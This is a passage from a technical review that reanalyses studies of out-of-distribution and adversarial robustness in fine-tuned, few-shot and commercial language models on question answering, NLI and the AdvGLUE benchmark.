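The most favourable evidence for the hypothesis comes from question answering. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. All but the zero-shot models learned from SQuAD, in which the answer to each question is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. The study then tested the models on 15 other datasets, including trivia, school science, medical articles and film plots. It scored answers by F1,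 which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

The baseline was a trend line through the fully fine-tuned models, most of which used a span-prediction head, a new output layer that picks the first and last word of the answer. Neither architecture nor size moved these models noticeably off the line. Zero-shot and in-context learning models were well above it, so they did better on the other datasets than their SQuAD scores would predict. The best model on SQuAD beat the best in-context learner by over 10 points there, but the two were about level on the other 15 datasets.

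The few-shot results show that a small training set is not enough by itself to improve robustness. Models fine-tuned on a few SQuAD examples with a span-prediction head stayed close to the trend line for full fine-tuning, while models that learned from equally few examples by generating the answer in response to a prompt were above it. Both had the same limited opportunity to learn SQuAD's quirks, but the prompted models could already answer some questions before training, whereas a randomly initialised head has no such ability to preserve.

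Further training appears to reduce this ability. When GPT models were fine-tuned with prompts, their effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, even though their SQuAD scores improved. Adapters, prefix-tuning and LoRA showed no noticeable difference in robustness from training all the weights, although freezing most of a model might be expected to preserve more of what it learned in pretraining.

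Two of the GPT models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, were more robust than the other few-shot prompted models. They were the only ones with more than a billion parameters, but they also differ in architecture from T5 and BART, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. The advantage of zero-shot and in-context learning also varied between datasets. On SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with search results, the advantage disappeared for all but the largest models. On new questions about Wikipedia articles, every model scored about as well as on SQuAD, so there was almost no loss for any method to prevent.

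Part of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues comes from the baseline. Awadalla and colleagues compared zero-shot models with fully fine-tuned ones, whereas Liu and colleagues compared them with a curve for prompt-based fine-tuning, which was above the curve for the classifier head when data were scarce. The tasks also differ, and Liu and colleagues suggest that zero-shot and few-shot models may do better when they generate text, because that is closer to their pretraining. Liu and colleagues could not test this with BERT, which fills a single gap and is poorly suited to producing multi-word answers.

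A later result from a commercial model is weakly consistent with the GPT curves. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) increased GPT-4o-mini's training set from 5,000 to 20,000 SNLI examples. The model's average on five easier OOD datasets fell from 81.0% to 79.2%, mostly because of one dataset, and its average on six harder ones barely changed.

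### How other papers cite these results

Two papers give conflicting summaries of the work of Liu and colleagues. Nookala and colleagues cite it as finding that prompt-based few-shot models are more robust on OOD data than fully fine-tuned ones. Awadalla and colleagues, writing at about the same time as Liu and colleagues, cite it as finding "no additional robustness" in few-shot fine-tuned models, and add that this agrees with their own evaluation. The finding matches their results for few-shot models with a span-prediction head, but not for prompted ones.

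Nookala and colleagues overstate the result from Liu and colleagues, who found a benefit from prompting in one model, BERT-base, on average across test sets and only with small training sets. Liu and colleagues compared prompting with a classifier head at the same in-distribution accuracy, so the baseline was another weak model rather than one trained on all the data. OOD accuracy usually rises with in-distribution accuracy, so a fully fine-tuned model will often still give more correct answers on a new dataset than a few-shot model with better effective robustness. The results favour a prompt over a classifier head when only 16 labelled examples per class are available, but they don't justify discarding most of a training set that has thousands.

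## Commercial language models fine-tuned for natural language inference

Commercial language models are far more capable than BERT or the early GPT models, but they can also lose accuracy on new data after fine-tuning. The company that sells such a model keeps the weights. Customers upload labelled examples, and the company trains a private copy for them to query. Stacey and colleagues used these services to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash and Cohere's Command R on SNLI, then tested them on eleven other NLI datasets.

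Each training set had 10,000 examples, or about 3,300 per class. Few-shot studies usually use 16 per class (K = 16), so this is not a few-shot experiment. Stacey and colleagues used each service's default settings, which meant two passes through the data for GPT-4o-mini, one for Command R and 13 for Gemini. They averaged results over five runs with different random seeds.

### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

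Six of the eleven test sets form a hard group. Three are the successive rounds of ANLI, each written to fool a stronger model than the last. The fourth is WANLI, for which GPT-3 generated pairs modelled on difficult MNLI examples and people then edited and labelled them. The fifth, COPA-NLI, turns the choices in COPA into hypotheses. For example, if the premise is that an item was packed in bubble wrap, the hypothesis is that being fragile is a more likely cause than being small. COPA-NLI has two labels, so random guessing is 50% accurate. The sixth is the part of INLI in which the premise implies the hypothesis without stating it. In one pair, neighbours whisper as Mrs Lopez drops an empty chip bag on her overgrown lawn, and the hypothesis is that they dislike how she neglects her property.

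The five easier sets are the rest of INLI, two MNLI test sets (one with the same genres as MNLI's training data and one with different genres), FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) and SciTail (school science). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after | Gemini before | Gemini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.0 | 92.5 | 82.4 | 92.6 |
| ANLI round 1 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 79.7 | 72.7 |
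| ANLI round 2 | 63.9 | 58.1 | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| ANLI round 3 | 58.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
| COPA-NLI | 63.6 | 56.2 | 92.3 | 75.8 |
| INLI, implied | 60.8 | 61.4 | 85.1 | 58.8 |
| WANLI | 64.9 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| Average of hard sets | 64.8 | 59.6 | 76.9 | 65.9 |
| MNLI, same genres | 84.6 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| MNLI, other genres | 85.1 | 87.2 | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| FEVER | 73.5 | 71.2 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
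| SciTail | 84.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| INLI, other | 87.3 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Average of easier sets | 83.0 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 81.4 |

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini both improved on SNLI and got worse on the hard sets. On the easier sets, GPT-4o-mini lost 3.4 points and Gemini gained 2.2. Stacey and colleagues give no scores for Command R before fine-tuning.

A few datasets account for much of the change. Gemini lost 26 points on implied conclusions and 17 on COPA-NLI, but an average of 5.7 on the other four hard sets. GPT-4o-mini's loss on the easier sets came mainly from SciTail and INLI. Both models improved on MNLI, which is built much like SNLI.

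Gemini's drop on implied conclusions may be partly due to a difference in how the datasets define entailment. SNLI counts a hypothesis as entailed only if it is definitely true, so a model trained on SNLI has reason to label the hypothesis about Mrs Lopez neutral, while INLI counts it as entailed. A model that has learned the stricter definition has not necessarily become worse at reasoning, though this is a real problem for users who want the looser one.

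Recent language models also seem able to do the basic task without SNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight models without fine-tuning, and each correctly labeled 93–98% of 148 new pairs that avoided the best-known cues in the hypothesis. These pairs were easy, and most had only one human annotator, but the result suggests that much of what a commercial model learns from SNLI is the habits of the dataset's annotators.

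### Reasoning before the answer

The models before and after fine-tuning differ in how they answer as well as in their weights. Before fine-tuning, the models saw three worked examples in the prompt and reasoned step by step before giving a label. Stacey and colleagues did not train the fine-tuned models to reason, partly to save money, so some of the loss on hard sets may come from answering without reasoning. Separating this effect from that of the new weights would require the original models' scores when they answer directly, which the study doesn't include.

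In a smaller experiment, Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 mathematics problems from one dataset, again without reasoning, and tested it on seven others. Its average score on those seven rose from 15.9% to 19.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from MinervaMATH, and the average of the other six barely changed (from 16.1% to 16.2%). The scores before fine-tuning are so low that the original model probably wasn't reasoning at length either. If so, this is the one experiment in which the form of the answer stayed roughly constant, and it showed no general OOD loss. The result is suggestive, but mathematics is too different from NLI for it to settle the question.

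### How the choice of hard sets affects the result

Stacey and colleagues classed a dataset as hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. This is a flaw in the comparison, because a dataset is more likely to fall below the threshold if fine-tuning lowered the model's score on it unusually sharply. On ANLI round 1, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.0% before fine-tuning and 66.0% afterwards.

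If the threshold had applied to the scores from before fine-tuning, ANLI round 1 would count as easier and the other ten sets would stay where they are. GPT-4o-mini's loss would then shrink from 5.1 points to 4.0 on the hard sets and grow from 3.4 to 4.7 on the easier sets. The finding that GPT-4o-mini loses more on hard data than on easy data therefore depends on which scores are used to separate the two groups.

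The split didn't use Gemini's scores, so chance errors in GPT-4o-mini's scores can't explain why Gemini lost 11 points on the hard sets. But Gemini was also trained on SNLI, so its result doesn't rule out the possibility that the threshold selects datasets whose labelling conflicts with SNLI's, in which case both models should do badly on them after training. Only two datasets, ANLI round 3 and WANLI, would count as hard based on Gemini's own scores before fine-tuning. Gemini lost an average of 4.2 points on those two and 5.1 on the other nine, so the contrast between hard and easier sets disappears for Gemini as well.

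An average over all eleven datasets avoids the problem. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini fell from 73.1% to 68.7% and Gemini from 77.9% to 72.9%. Both models therefore lost four to five points overall, less than the 11 points Gemini lost on the hard sets.

The loss also occurs with MNLI. After training on 10,000 MNLI examples, GPT-4o-mini averaged 56.8% on the six hard sets, 8.0 points below its score before fine-tuning, and it did no better than guessing on COPA-NLI. The loss also appeared with a smaller training set. After training on 5,000 SNLI examples, GPT-4o-mini averaged 59.7% on the hard sets. Stacey and colleagues didn't test fewer than 5,000 examples, so their results don't show how few are enough to cause the loss.

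### Comparison with encoder models

Stacey and colleagues also trained encoder models, the group that includes BERT and RoBERTa, on all 550,000 SNLI examples. DeBERTa-large performed best.

| Fine-tuned model | SNLI examples | SNLI | Hard sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 550,000 | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | 550,000 | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
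| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 10,000 | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

The commercial models scored 11 to 17 points higher than DeBERTa-large on the hard sets, although their accuracy on SNLI was nearly the same. Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini and Gemini less robust, but they were still more robust than the encoders. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness.

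Much of the gap comes from ANLI, whose writers created examples to fool BERT and RoBERTa models. RoBERTa-large scored 29% and 28% on the second and third rounds, below the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini led DeBERTa-large by 15.9 points on ANLI and by 6.5 points on the other three hard sets, but was slightly behind on WANLI.

The two groups of models also differ in size, amount of pretraining and usually how they produce an answer, since encoders normally have a classifier head. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) cites evidence that a randomly initialised head can distort what a model learned in pretraining, and warns against comparing models with such a head directly with models fine-tuned through a prompt.

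Encoders can also do well on other kinds of altered text. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) added emoji and other informal noise to NLI data. On SNLI, the accuracy of a fine-tuned RoBERTa fell from 93.1% to 82.1%, and that of zero-shot GPT-4o-mini fell from 87.9% to 81.6%. RoBERTa lost more but was still at least as accurate, and on MNLI it stayed more than five points ahead. RoBERTa had an advantage in these tests because it was tested on the dataset it had trained on.

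### Remedies that change only the training data

Many established remedies for shortcuts change the training loss. Some give less weight to examples that a deliberately biased model already gets right, and others minimise the loss on whichever group of examples the model handles worst. Utama and colleagues added an L2 penalty to the loss, which also requires the original weights. Commercial services accept examples and a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data, but the company computes the loss, so customers can't reweight it or add a term.

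Customers can still choose the training examples. They could add large amounts of data, but Stacey and colleagues rule this out as too expensive. They estimate that training GPT-4o-mini with existing collections of extra NLI data would cost between $55 and $550, compared with $5 for 10,000 examples. This expense matters less for a company that needs one model than for a study that involves training more than 200.

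They therefore kept the total at 10,000 and replaced 1,500 SNLI examples, 500 from each class, with others. They tried several ways of choosing the replacements:

- Uncertain examples are those on which an already fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini spreads its probability most evenly over the three labels. The measure is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10.
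- Difficult examples are those to which GPT-4o-mini, before fine-tuning, gives the highest score when asked to rate difficulty from 1 to 10.
- Misclassified examples are those that the fine-tuned model gets wrong.
- Joined hypotheses combine three hypotheses about the same premise into one. The result is a contradiction if any part is one. Otherwise it is neutral if any part is neutral, and an entailment only if all three parts are.
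- Synthetic examples come from the model itself before fine-tuning, in 51 settings such as legal contracts and pub conversations. The model labels each pair eight times, and only pairs with eight matching labels go into the training set. Simple examples have a premise of one or four sentences. For complex ones, most of the prompts ask for a hypothesis that relates to two different sentences of a four-sentence premise.

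One of the researchers also checked the labels of 50 examples from most of these sources. All accuracies below are for GPT-4o-mini.

| Replacement examples | Hard sets | Easier sets | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SNLI only) | 59.6 | 79.6 | 4% |
| Uncertain | 61.1 | 80.3 | 24% |
| Difficult | 60.5 | 79.9 | 16% |
| Misclassified | 59.4 | 78.6 | 54% |
| Joined hypotheses | 60.8 | 78.9 | – |
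| Synthetic, short and simple | 58.8 | 83.3 | 4% |
| Synthetic, long and simple | 58.4 | 82.5 | – |
| Synthetic, long and complex | 60.9 | 82.2 | 12% |
| No fine-tuning at all | 64.8 | 83.0 | – |

Uncertain examples gave the best average on the hard sets, but they recovered only 1.5 of the 5.1 points lost. With 20 random seeds instead of five, the gain was 0.9 points, which was statistically significant. However, about four fifths of it came from one of the six hard sets, COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.9%. Almost all of the gain from joined hypotheses also came from COPA-NLI. There is therefore little evidence that either remedy improves performance on hard data in general.

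Misclassified examples did not help, probably because more than half of their labels were wrong. When a model's prediction differs from an SNLI label, the prediction is often correct. When Stacey and colleagues kept only the uncertain examples that the model had classified correctly, the gain on the hard sets disappeared. They suggest that the remaining examples were too easy.

On the easier test sets, simple synthetic examples brought GPT-4o-mini back to its level before fine-tuning, with half of the gain coming from SciTail. The examples did not need to match the subject matter of the test. On MNLI texts, synthetic data written for the same genres gave 87.8%, and data from unrelated settings gave 87.9%. Simple synthetic examples brought no improvement when the training set was MNLI, which already covers several genres. Variety is therefore a likely reason why they help a model trained on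 SNLI, which consists of descriptions of photographs.

Complex synthetic examples were the only remedy that clearly improved results on both the hard and the easier sets. GPT-4o-mini improved by two to three points on every round of ANLI, whose premises are also several sentences long. Gemini improved from 81.4% to 83.5% on the easier sets and from 65.9% to 68.7% on the hard ones, where it was still eight points worse than before fine-tuning. Command R, which trained on examples written by GPT-4o-mini, improved on the easier sets but fell from 59.5% to 58.2% on the hard ones.

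Another remedy removes misleading content from the examples instead of adding new ones. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) had GPT-4o-mini replace the events in both training and test problems with random letters, so that "husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1". Models with about 3 billion parameters, trained on 100 of these examples, did better on out-of-distribution problems than models with ordinary fine-tuning. The problems came from tests of causal and logical reasoning, where the answer depends only on the structure of the problem. The method could not transfer directly to SNLI, where the answer also depends on what the words mean, such as knowing that someone who is asleep is not dancing.

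### Newer models and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning remains attractive despite these losses because it works well on data like the training set. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA scored over three points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on each of two classification datasets, even though Claude was given five examples in the prompt.

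Fine-tuned models have also continued to perform worse on other data, though the 2026 evidence comes mostly from tasks other than NLI. Qwen2-VL models became clearly worse at general programming after *TurtleAI* (2026) fine-tuned them to write programs that draw pictures. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which concerns models that grade other models' answers, recommends using a large model zero-shot rather than fine-tuning it on data from a different domain.

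Training on worked reasoning can have the opposite effect. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little in some other areas and had got worse in others. After eight passes, it was better than the original model in most of these other areas. The table shows accuracy after eight passes with different training data.

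| Training data | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, with only the final summary | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics with lower-quality solutions | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Whether fine-tuning helps or harms in other areas depends heavily on what the training examples contain. Smaller models gained little or got worse, and training on long reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. These models had only been pretrained, so they had more to gain than GPT-4o-mini or Gemini, which their makers had already trained to follow instructions.

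Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers have sometimes mistaken the effects of too little training for a failure to generalise. Too little training is unlikely to explain the NLI results, because Gemini was trained for 13 passes over its data and still lost accuracy on all six hard sets. The lack of reasoning in the SNLI examples is a more likely explanation.

Reinforcement learning can train reasoning without worked solutions. The model writes its own reasoning and answer, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that this did better than supervised fine-tuning for legal translation, and lists earlier studies in which it also generalised better to out-of-distribution data, including one on medical questions where the advantage was eight points. A possible reason, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional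 Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), is that reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to copy frequent patterns from its training data. Ren and colleagues object that some of the best-known comparisons gave supervised fine-tuning no long reasoning to learn from, or stopped it early.

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 to 32 billion parameters for NLI. The models generate several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to their original values. Accuracy improved on SNLI and MNLI and also on ANLI and HANS, so the trade-off that Stacey and colleagues found is not inevitable. But ANLI was available as training data, so the gain on it is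 not evidence of OOD robustness. Miralles-González and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gains that Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues reported from training models to explain their answers, but got much lower scores.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model more robust when the original model is poor at the task. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) measured how much accuracy code models lose when someone alters the input. The average relative drop was 78.2% before fine-tuning, 12.8% after fine-tuning on unaltered examples and 8.2% after fine-tuning on altered ones.

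For classification, training on several tasks at once may limit the damage. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, gave each task its own prompt and found that the benefits partly carried over to tasks in neighbouring domains. But when texts resembled those from training, the models sometimes ignored a new prompt, as if the old task still applied. Mixing in general instruction-following examples reduced this problem and kept the gains in classification. Customers could do the same through a commercial service, because it changes only the training data. Stacey and colleagues did not try it, and all their replacement examples were NLI pairs.

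## Few-shot methods on the Adversarial GLUE benchmark

Someone who wants an abusive message to get past a filter can keep rewording it until the filter fails. Researchers have applied few-shot prompting to hate speech and toxicity detection, so it matters whether these models withstand such rewording. Nookala and colleagues were the first to test few-shot prompting methods on deliberately altered text. They concluded that plain prompt-based fine-tuning gives less robust models than training on full datasets, and that adding unlabelled text or several prompts reverses this. Their results support the benefit of these additions better than the claim about plain prompting.

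### Building AdvGLUE

GLUE is a collection of English language-understanding tasks, and AdvGLUE is an adversarial version of five of them. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) started from examples in SST-2, QQP, MNLI, RTE and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). They used 14 attack methods. Five change words, five change or extend sentences, and four supply examples that people wrote or built from templates.

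| Kind of change | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Misspells or splits the words that matter most to the prediction | "a huge influx" becomes "a hu ge influx" |
| Word substitution | Takes replacements from similar word vectors, BERT's predictions or a knowledge base | "influenced your life" becomes "infected your life" |
| Syntax | Changes the grammatical form of the sentence | "Jobs has never" becomes "Jobs had never" |
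| Distraction | Adds text that doesn't affect the answer | "and true is true" at the end of a hypothesis |
| Human-written | Tests negation, time, numbers or other difficulties | "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." |

Wang and colleagues used automated searches to find word changes that would fool three models trained on GLUE data (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models), and kept an example only if it fooled all three. They also discarded word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the benchmark if at least four chose the original label. Wang and colleagues exempted distraction and human-written examples from these checks because they considered them already valid.

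Automatic filters and human checks together rejected about 90% of the automatically generated examples. On SST-2, the synonym attack TextFooler had a success rate of 95%, but only 9% when counting just the examples that survived the filters. Both Wang and colleagues and Nookala and colleagues describe the rejected 90% as invalid, which is too strong. The automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples before anyone read them, and an example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can be valid. Among the examples that people did read, annotators disagreed on 30–40%, and another 20–30% had changed their label. Human checks were therefore necessary, but the share of bad examples among those checked was 50–70%.

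Wang and colleagues published 738 examples and kept another 4,978 as a hidden test set, so researchers have to submit their models to have them evaluated on it. Fully fine-tuned models scored much lower on the hidden set than on GLUE. BERT-large's average score fell from 85.8% to 33.7%, and the average for ALBERT-xxlarge, a masked language model with 235 million parameters, fell from 91.9% to 59.2%.

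### LM-BFF, PET and iPET

Nookala and colleagues used ALBERT-xxlarge for their main experiment, with K = 64 and five runs. They counted MNLI's two test sets as separate tasks, which makes six. They tested three prompting methods and a few-shot classifier head.

LM-BFF ("better few-shot fine-tuning of language models"), the full method of Gao and colleagues, adds worked examples, or demonstrations, to the input. It uses one training example from each class, with the correct answer word filled in. For instance, it might add "Two hours I will never get back. It was terrible. A joy from start to finish. It was great." to the prompt "No reason to watch it. It was ___." Fine-tuning is otherwise the same.

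The demonstrations should resemble the input. Gao and colleagues use a separate model to convert every sentence into a vector, rank the training examples of each class by similarity to the input, and draw demonstrations from the top half. At test time, they run the model with several sets of demonstrations and average the predictions. With 16 training examples per class, demonstrations raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on SNLI from 77.2% to 79.7% but made no difference on SST-2.

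PET (Pattern-Exploiting Training) uses several prompts and no demonstrations. Schick and Schütze fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each prompt *p* and combine their raw scores for each label *l*:

$$s(l \mid x) = \frac{\sum_p w(p)\, s_p(l \mid x)}{\sum_p w(p)}$$

The weight *w*(*p*) is either 1 for every prompt or the accuracy that the prompt achieved on the training examples before fine-tuning. Averaging can keep the prediction correct when an attack works on only one model. Suppose a typo makes one of four models score "positive" higher by 1.0, while the others still score "negative" higher by 1.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, the average score for "negative" is still higher by 0.3.

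In the original method, the ensemble then labels a large set of unlabelled texts, and a single model with a classifier head learns from those labels. Nookala and colleagues left out this last stage and used the ensemble of four prompts directly.

iPET repeats the labelling in rounds, which Schick and Schütze call generations. Nookala and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. They drew two training sets of 64 examples per class and fine-tuned a model on each.
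2. Each model labelled unlabelled texts for the other, from a pool of 500.
3. New models trained on the original examples plus the newly labelled ones, which tripled the size of the training set.
4. They repeated the process until they had three generations, and tested the last.

Some of these labels are wrong, so Schick and Schütze favour texts on which the labelling models are confident, because confident predictions are usually more accurate.

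### Results for the five methods

These are averages over the six tasks, in percent.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data classifier head | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3 |
| Few-shot classifier head | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1 |
| LM-BFF | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9 |
| PET | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2 |
| iPET | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1 |

Nookala and colleagues rank the methods by relative drop, which puts the few-shot classifier head in first place and LM-BFF in last. But their adversarial accuracies differ by only 0.4 points. LM-BFF drops more because it is 15 points more accurate on ordinary text.

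On SST-2, LM-BFF has a larger relative drop in accuracy than the few-shot head, mostly because it does better on unaltered reviews. The few-shot head falls from 85.6% on unaltered reviews to 56.2% on adversarial ones, a relative drop of 34.3%. LM-BFF falls from 94.0% to 54.1%, a relative drop of 42.4%. Both end near the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. If LM-BFF had started at 85.6% and still ended at 54.1%, its relative drop would have been 36.8%, so about 5.6 of the 8.1 points between the two drops come from its higher starting accuracy.

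On RTE, the relative drop in accuracy is even more misleading. The few-shot head barely learned the task, and its accuracy fell from 56.9% to 53.3%, a relative drop of 6.3%. LM-BFF fell from 78.1% to 58.8%, a relative drop of 24.7%, but it is still the better choice because it was more accurate both before and after the attack.

Models can score below chance on AdvGLUE because it contains examples selected to fool them. The smallest ALBERT model scored 34.2% on the adversarial SST-2 examples, where chance is 50%. But a model that has barely learned the task tends to score near chance on both the original and adversarial examples, as the few-shot head did on RTE.

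LM-BFF was clearly weaker than the few-shot head only on QQP, where its adversarial accuracy was 46.2%, against 57.2% for the head, although both varied widely between runs. Each method did better on three of the six tasks.

### The comparison with full fine-tuning

LM-BFF's adversarial accuracy was eight points below that of full fine-tuning, although their relative drops differed by only 1.6 points. Nookala and colleagues write that LM-BFF had the larger relative drop on four of the six tasks, but their figures show this for only three: SST-2, QQP and RTE. The QQP result also depends on the metric, since LM-BFF lost less than the fully fine-tuned model when measured by F1.

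The ranking changes again if we measure robustness by the number of percentage points lost, as *Decomposed Trust* (2025) does in its tests of compressed language models on a successor to AdvGLUE. Full fine-tuning is then the worst of the five methods, losing 32.4 points, compared with 30.1 for LM-BFF. Like relative drop, this measure favours weak models.

The full fine-tuning and few-shot results may come from different test examples. Nookala and colleagues' scores for full fine-tuning match those that Wang and colleagues had published for ALBERT-xxlarge on the hidden AdvGLUE test set. Nookala and colleagues say they also used the test set for their own models, but they seem to have used the small public set. That set has 81 RTE examples, so an accuracy averaged over five runs must be a multiple of 1/405, which rules out about 60% of percentages with one decimal place. QQP, with 78 examples,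 rules out slightly more, and the other tasks rule out less. All 12 adversarial accuracies for LM-BFF and the few-shot head are possible on the public set, which would happen by chance about once in 550 times.

If so, each few-shot score depends on between 78 and 162 different examples, which gives the six-task average a standard error of about two points. That error is too small to explain the gap between LM-BFF and full fine-tuning. But PET and iPET trail full fine-tuning by only one or two points, so adversarial accuracy can't show whether they are really worse. The QQP scores are especially hard to compare, because always answering "not duplicate" would score 70% on the hidden set and 59% on the public one.

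### Training examples, model size and encoder

Nookala and colleagues tested LM-BFF on SST-2 and on MNLI examples from the same genres as the training data, varying one factor at a time. The table shows how the number of examples affected the results, with relative drops calculated from the accuracies they reported.

| K | SST-2 ordinary | SST-2 adversarial | Drop | MNLI ordinary | MNLI adversarial | Drop |
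|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6 | 56.5 | 39.0 | 69.1 | 49.1 | 28.9 |
| 32 | 93.2 | 55.3 | 40.7 | 75.2 | 49.9 | 33.6 |
| 64 | 94.0 | 54.1 | 42.4 | 76.7 | 47.1 | 38.6 |
| 128 | 94.2 | 58.8 | 37.6 | 80.8 | 51.7 | 36.0 |
| 256 | 94.7 | 63.1 | 33.4 | 83.2 | 53.6 | 35.6 |

They conclude that more examples reduce the relative drop on both tasks. That holds from K = 64 upwards, but on MNLI the smallest drop is at K = 16. Adversarial accuracy is a better guide, and it was clearly higher at K = 256 than at K = 16 on both tasks. The main experiment used K = 64, which gave LM-BFF its worst results of the five settings on both tasks and by both measures.

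Larger models were more accurate under attack. Adversarial accuracy rose from 34.2% with the smallest ALBERT (12 million parameters) to 54.1% with the largest on SST-2, and from 32.9% to 47.1% on MNLI. The relative drop in accuracy on SST-2 shrank from 60% to 42%. On MNLI it showed no trend across the four sizes (37%, 35%, 42% and 39%), because ordinary accuracy rose about as fast as adversarial accuracy.

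The choice of encoder affects the main result. The next table shows the LM-BFF scores at K = 64 alongside the scores Wang and colleagues report for the same encoders after full fine-tuning.

| Encoder | Training | SST-2 ordinary | SST-2 adversarial | MNLI ordinary | MNLI adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | LM-BFF | 89.8 | 29.9 | 57.8 | 35.5 |
| BERT-large | Full data | 93.2 | 33.0 | 85.8 | 28.7 |
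| RoBERTa-large | LM-BFF | 93.5 | 58.8 | 77.5 | 53.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | Full data | 96.0 | 58.5 | 89.7 | 50.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | LM-BFF | 94.4 | 54.1 | 77.5 | 51.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | Full data | 95.2 | 66.8 | 89.3 | 51.8 |

With RoBERTa-large, LM-BFF did as well under attack as full fine-tuning and had a smaller relative drop on both tasks. Full fine-tuning had a clear advantage only with ALBERT on SST-2. The conclusion that plain few-shot prompting is less robust than full fine-tuning therefore depends partly on using ALBERT in the main experiment.

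These comparisons are rough, since the few-shot and full-data scores probably come from different examples. The attacks may also favour few-shot models, because Wang and colleagues designed them against fully trained BERT and RoBERTa. Few-shot versions of these encoders may have somewhat different weaknesses, and ALBERT was not a target at all.

Nookala and colleagues rank RoBERTa above ALBERT for robustness, but RoBERTa's lead on MNLI is only 1.9 points. Their results for ALBERT at K = 64 vary by more than that, from 47.1% in the main experiment to 51.6% in the encoder comparison. With full training, ALBERT's average on AdvGLUE is nine points higher than RoBERTa's, and BERT's is well below both.

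### Possible reasons for the gains from PET and iPET

PET and iPET had adversarial accuracy six to seven points higher than LM-BFF's, though their ordinary accuracy was slightly lower. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a small relative drop in accuracy, because lower ordinary accuracy can't explain the higher adversarial accuracy.

Nookala and colleagues suggest that iPET is more robust because unlabelled text exposes the model to more varied language. They cite work on image recognition in which unlabelled data improved robustness almost as much as labelled data. However, the models in that work trained on attacked images, whereas iPET adds only ordinary text. iPET also had more labelled data, with up to 128 examples per class across its two training sets. The extra labels can't explain the whole gain, because LM-BFF with 256 examples per class still scored lower than iPET under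 attack, by 2.8 points on SST-2 and 6.7 on MNLI.

They explain PET's result by saying that an ensemble is less sensitive to the wording of both the prompt and the input. This is plausible, but LM-BFF also averages several predictions for each input, without obvious benefit. The difference may be that LM-BFF's predictions all come from one set of weights, so they share the same weaknesses, while PET averages separately trained models.

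The experiment can't isolate the effect of using several prompts, because PET differs from LM-BFF in other ways. PET uses no demonstrations, trains for 250 steps instead of 1,000, and on film reviews uses "good" and "bad" instead of "great" and "terrible". Demonstrations might make a model easier to fool. Testing this would require a model fine-tuned with a single prompt and no demonstrations. This is the usual form of prompt-based fine-tuning, but Nookala and colleagues did not include it.

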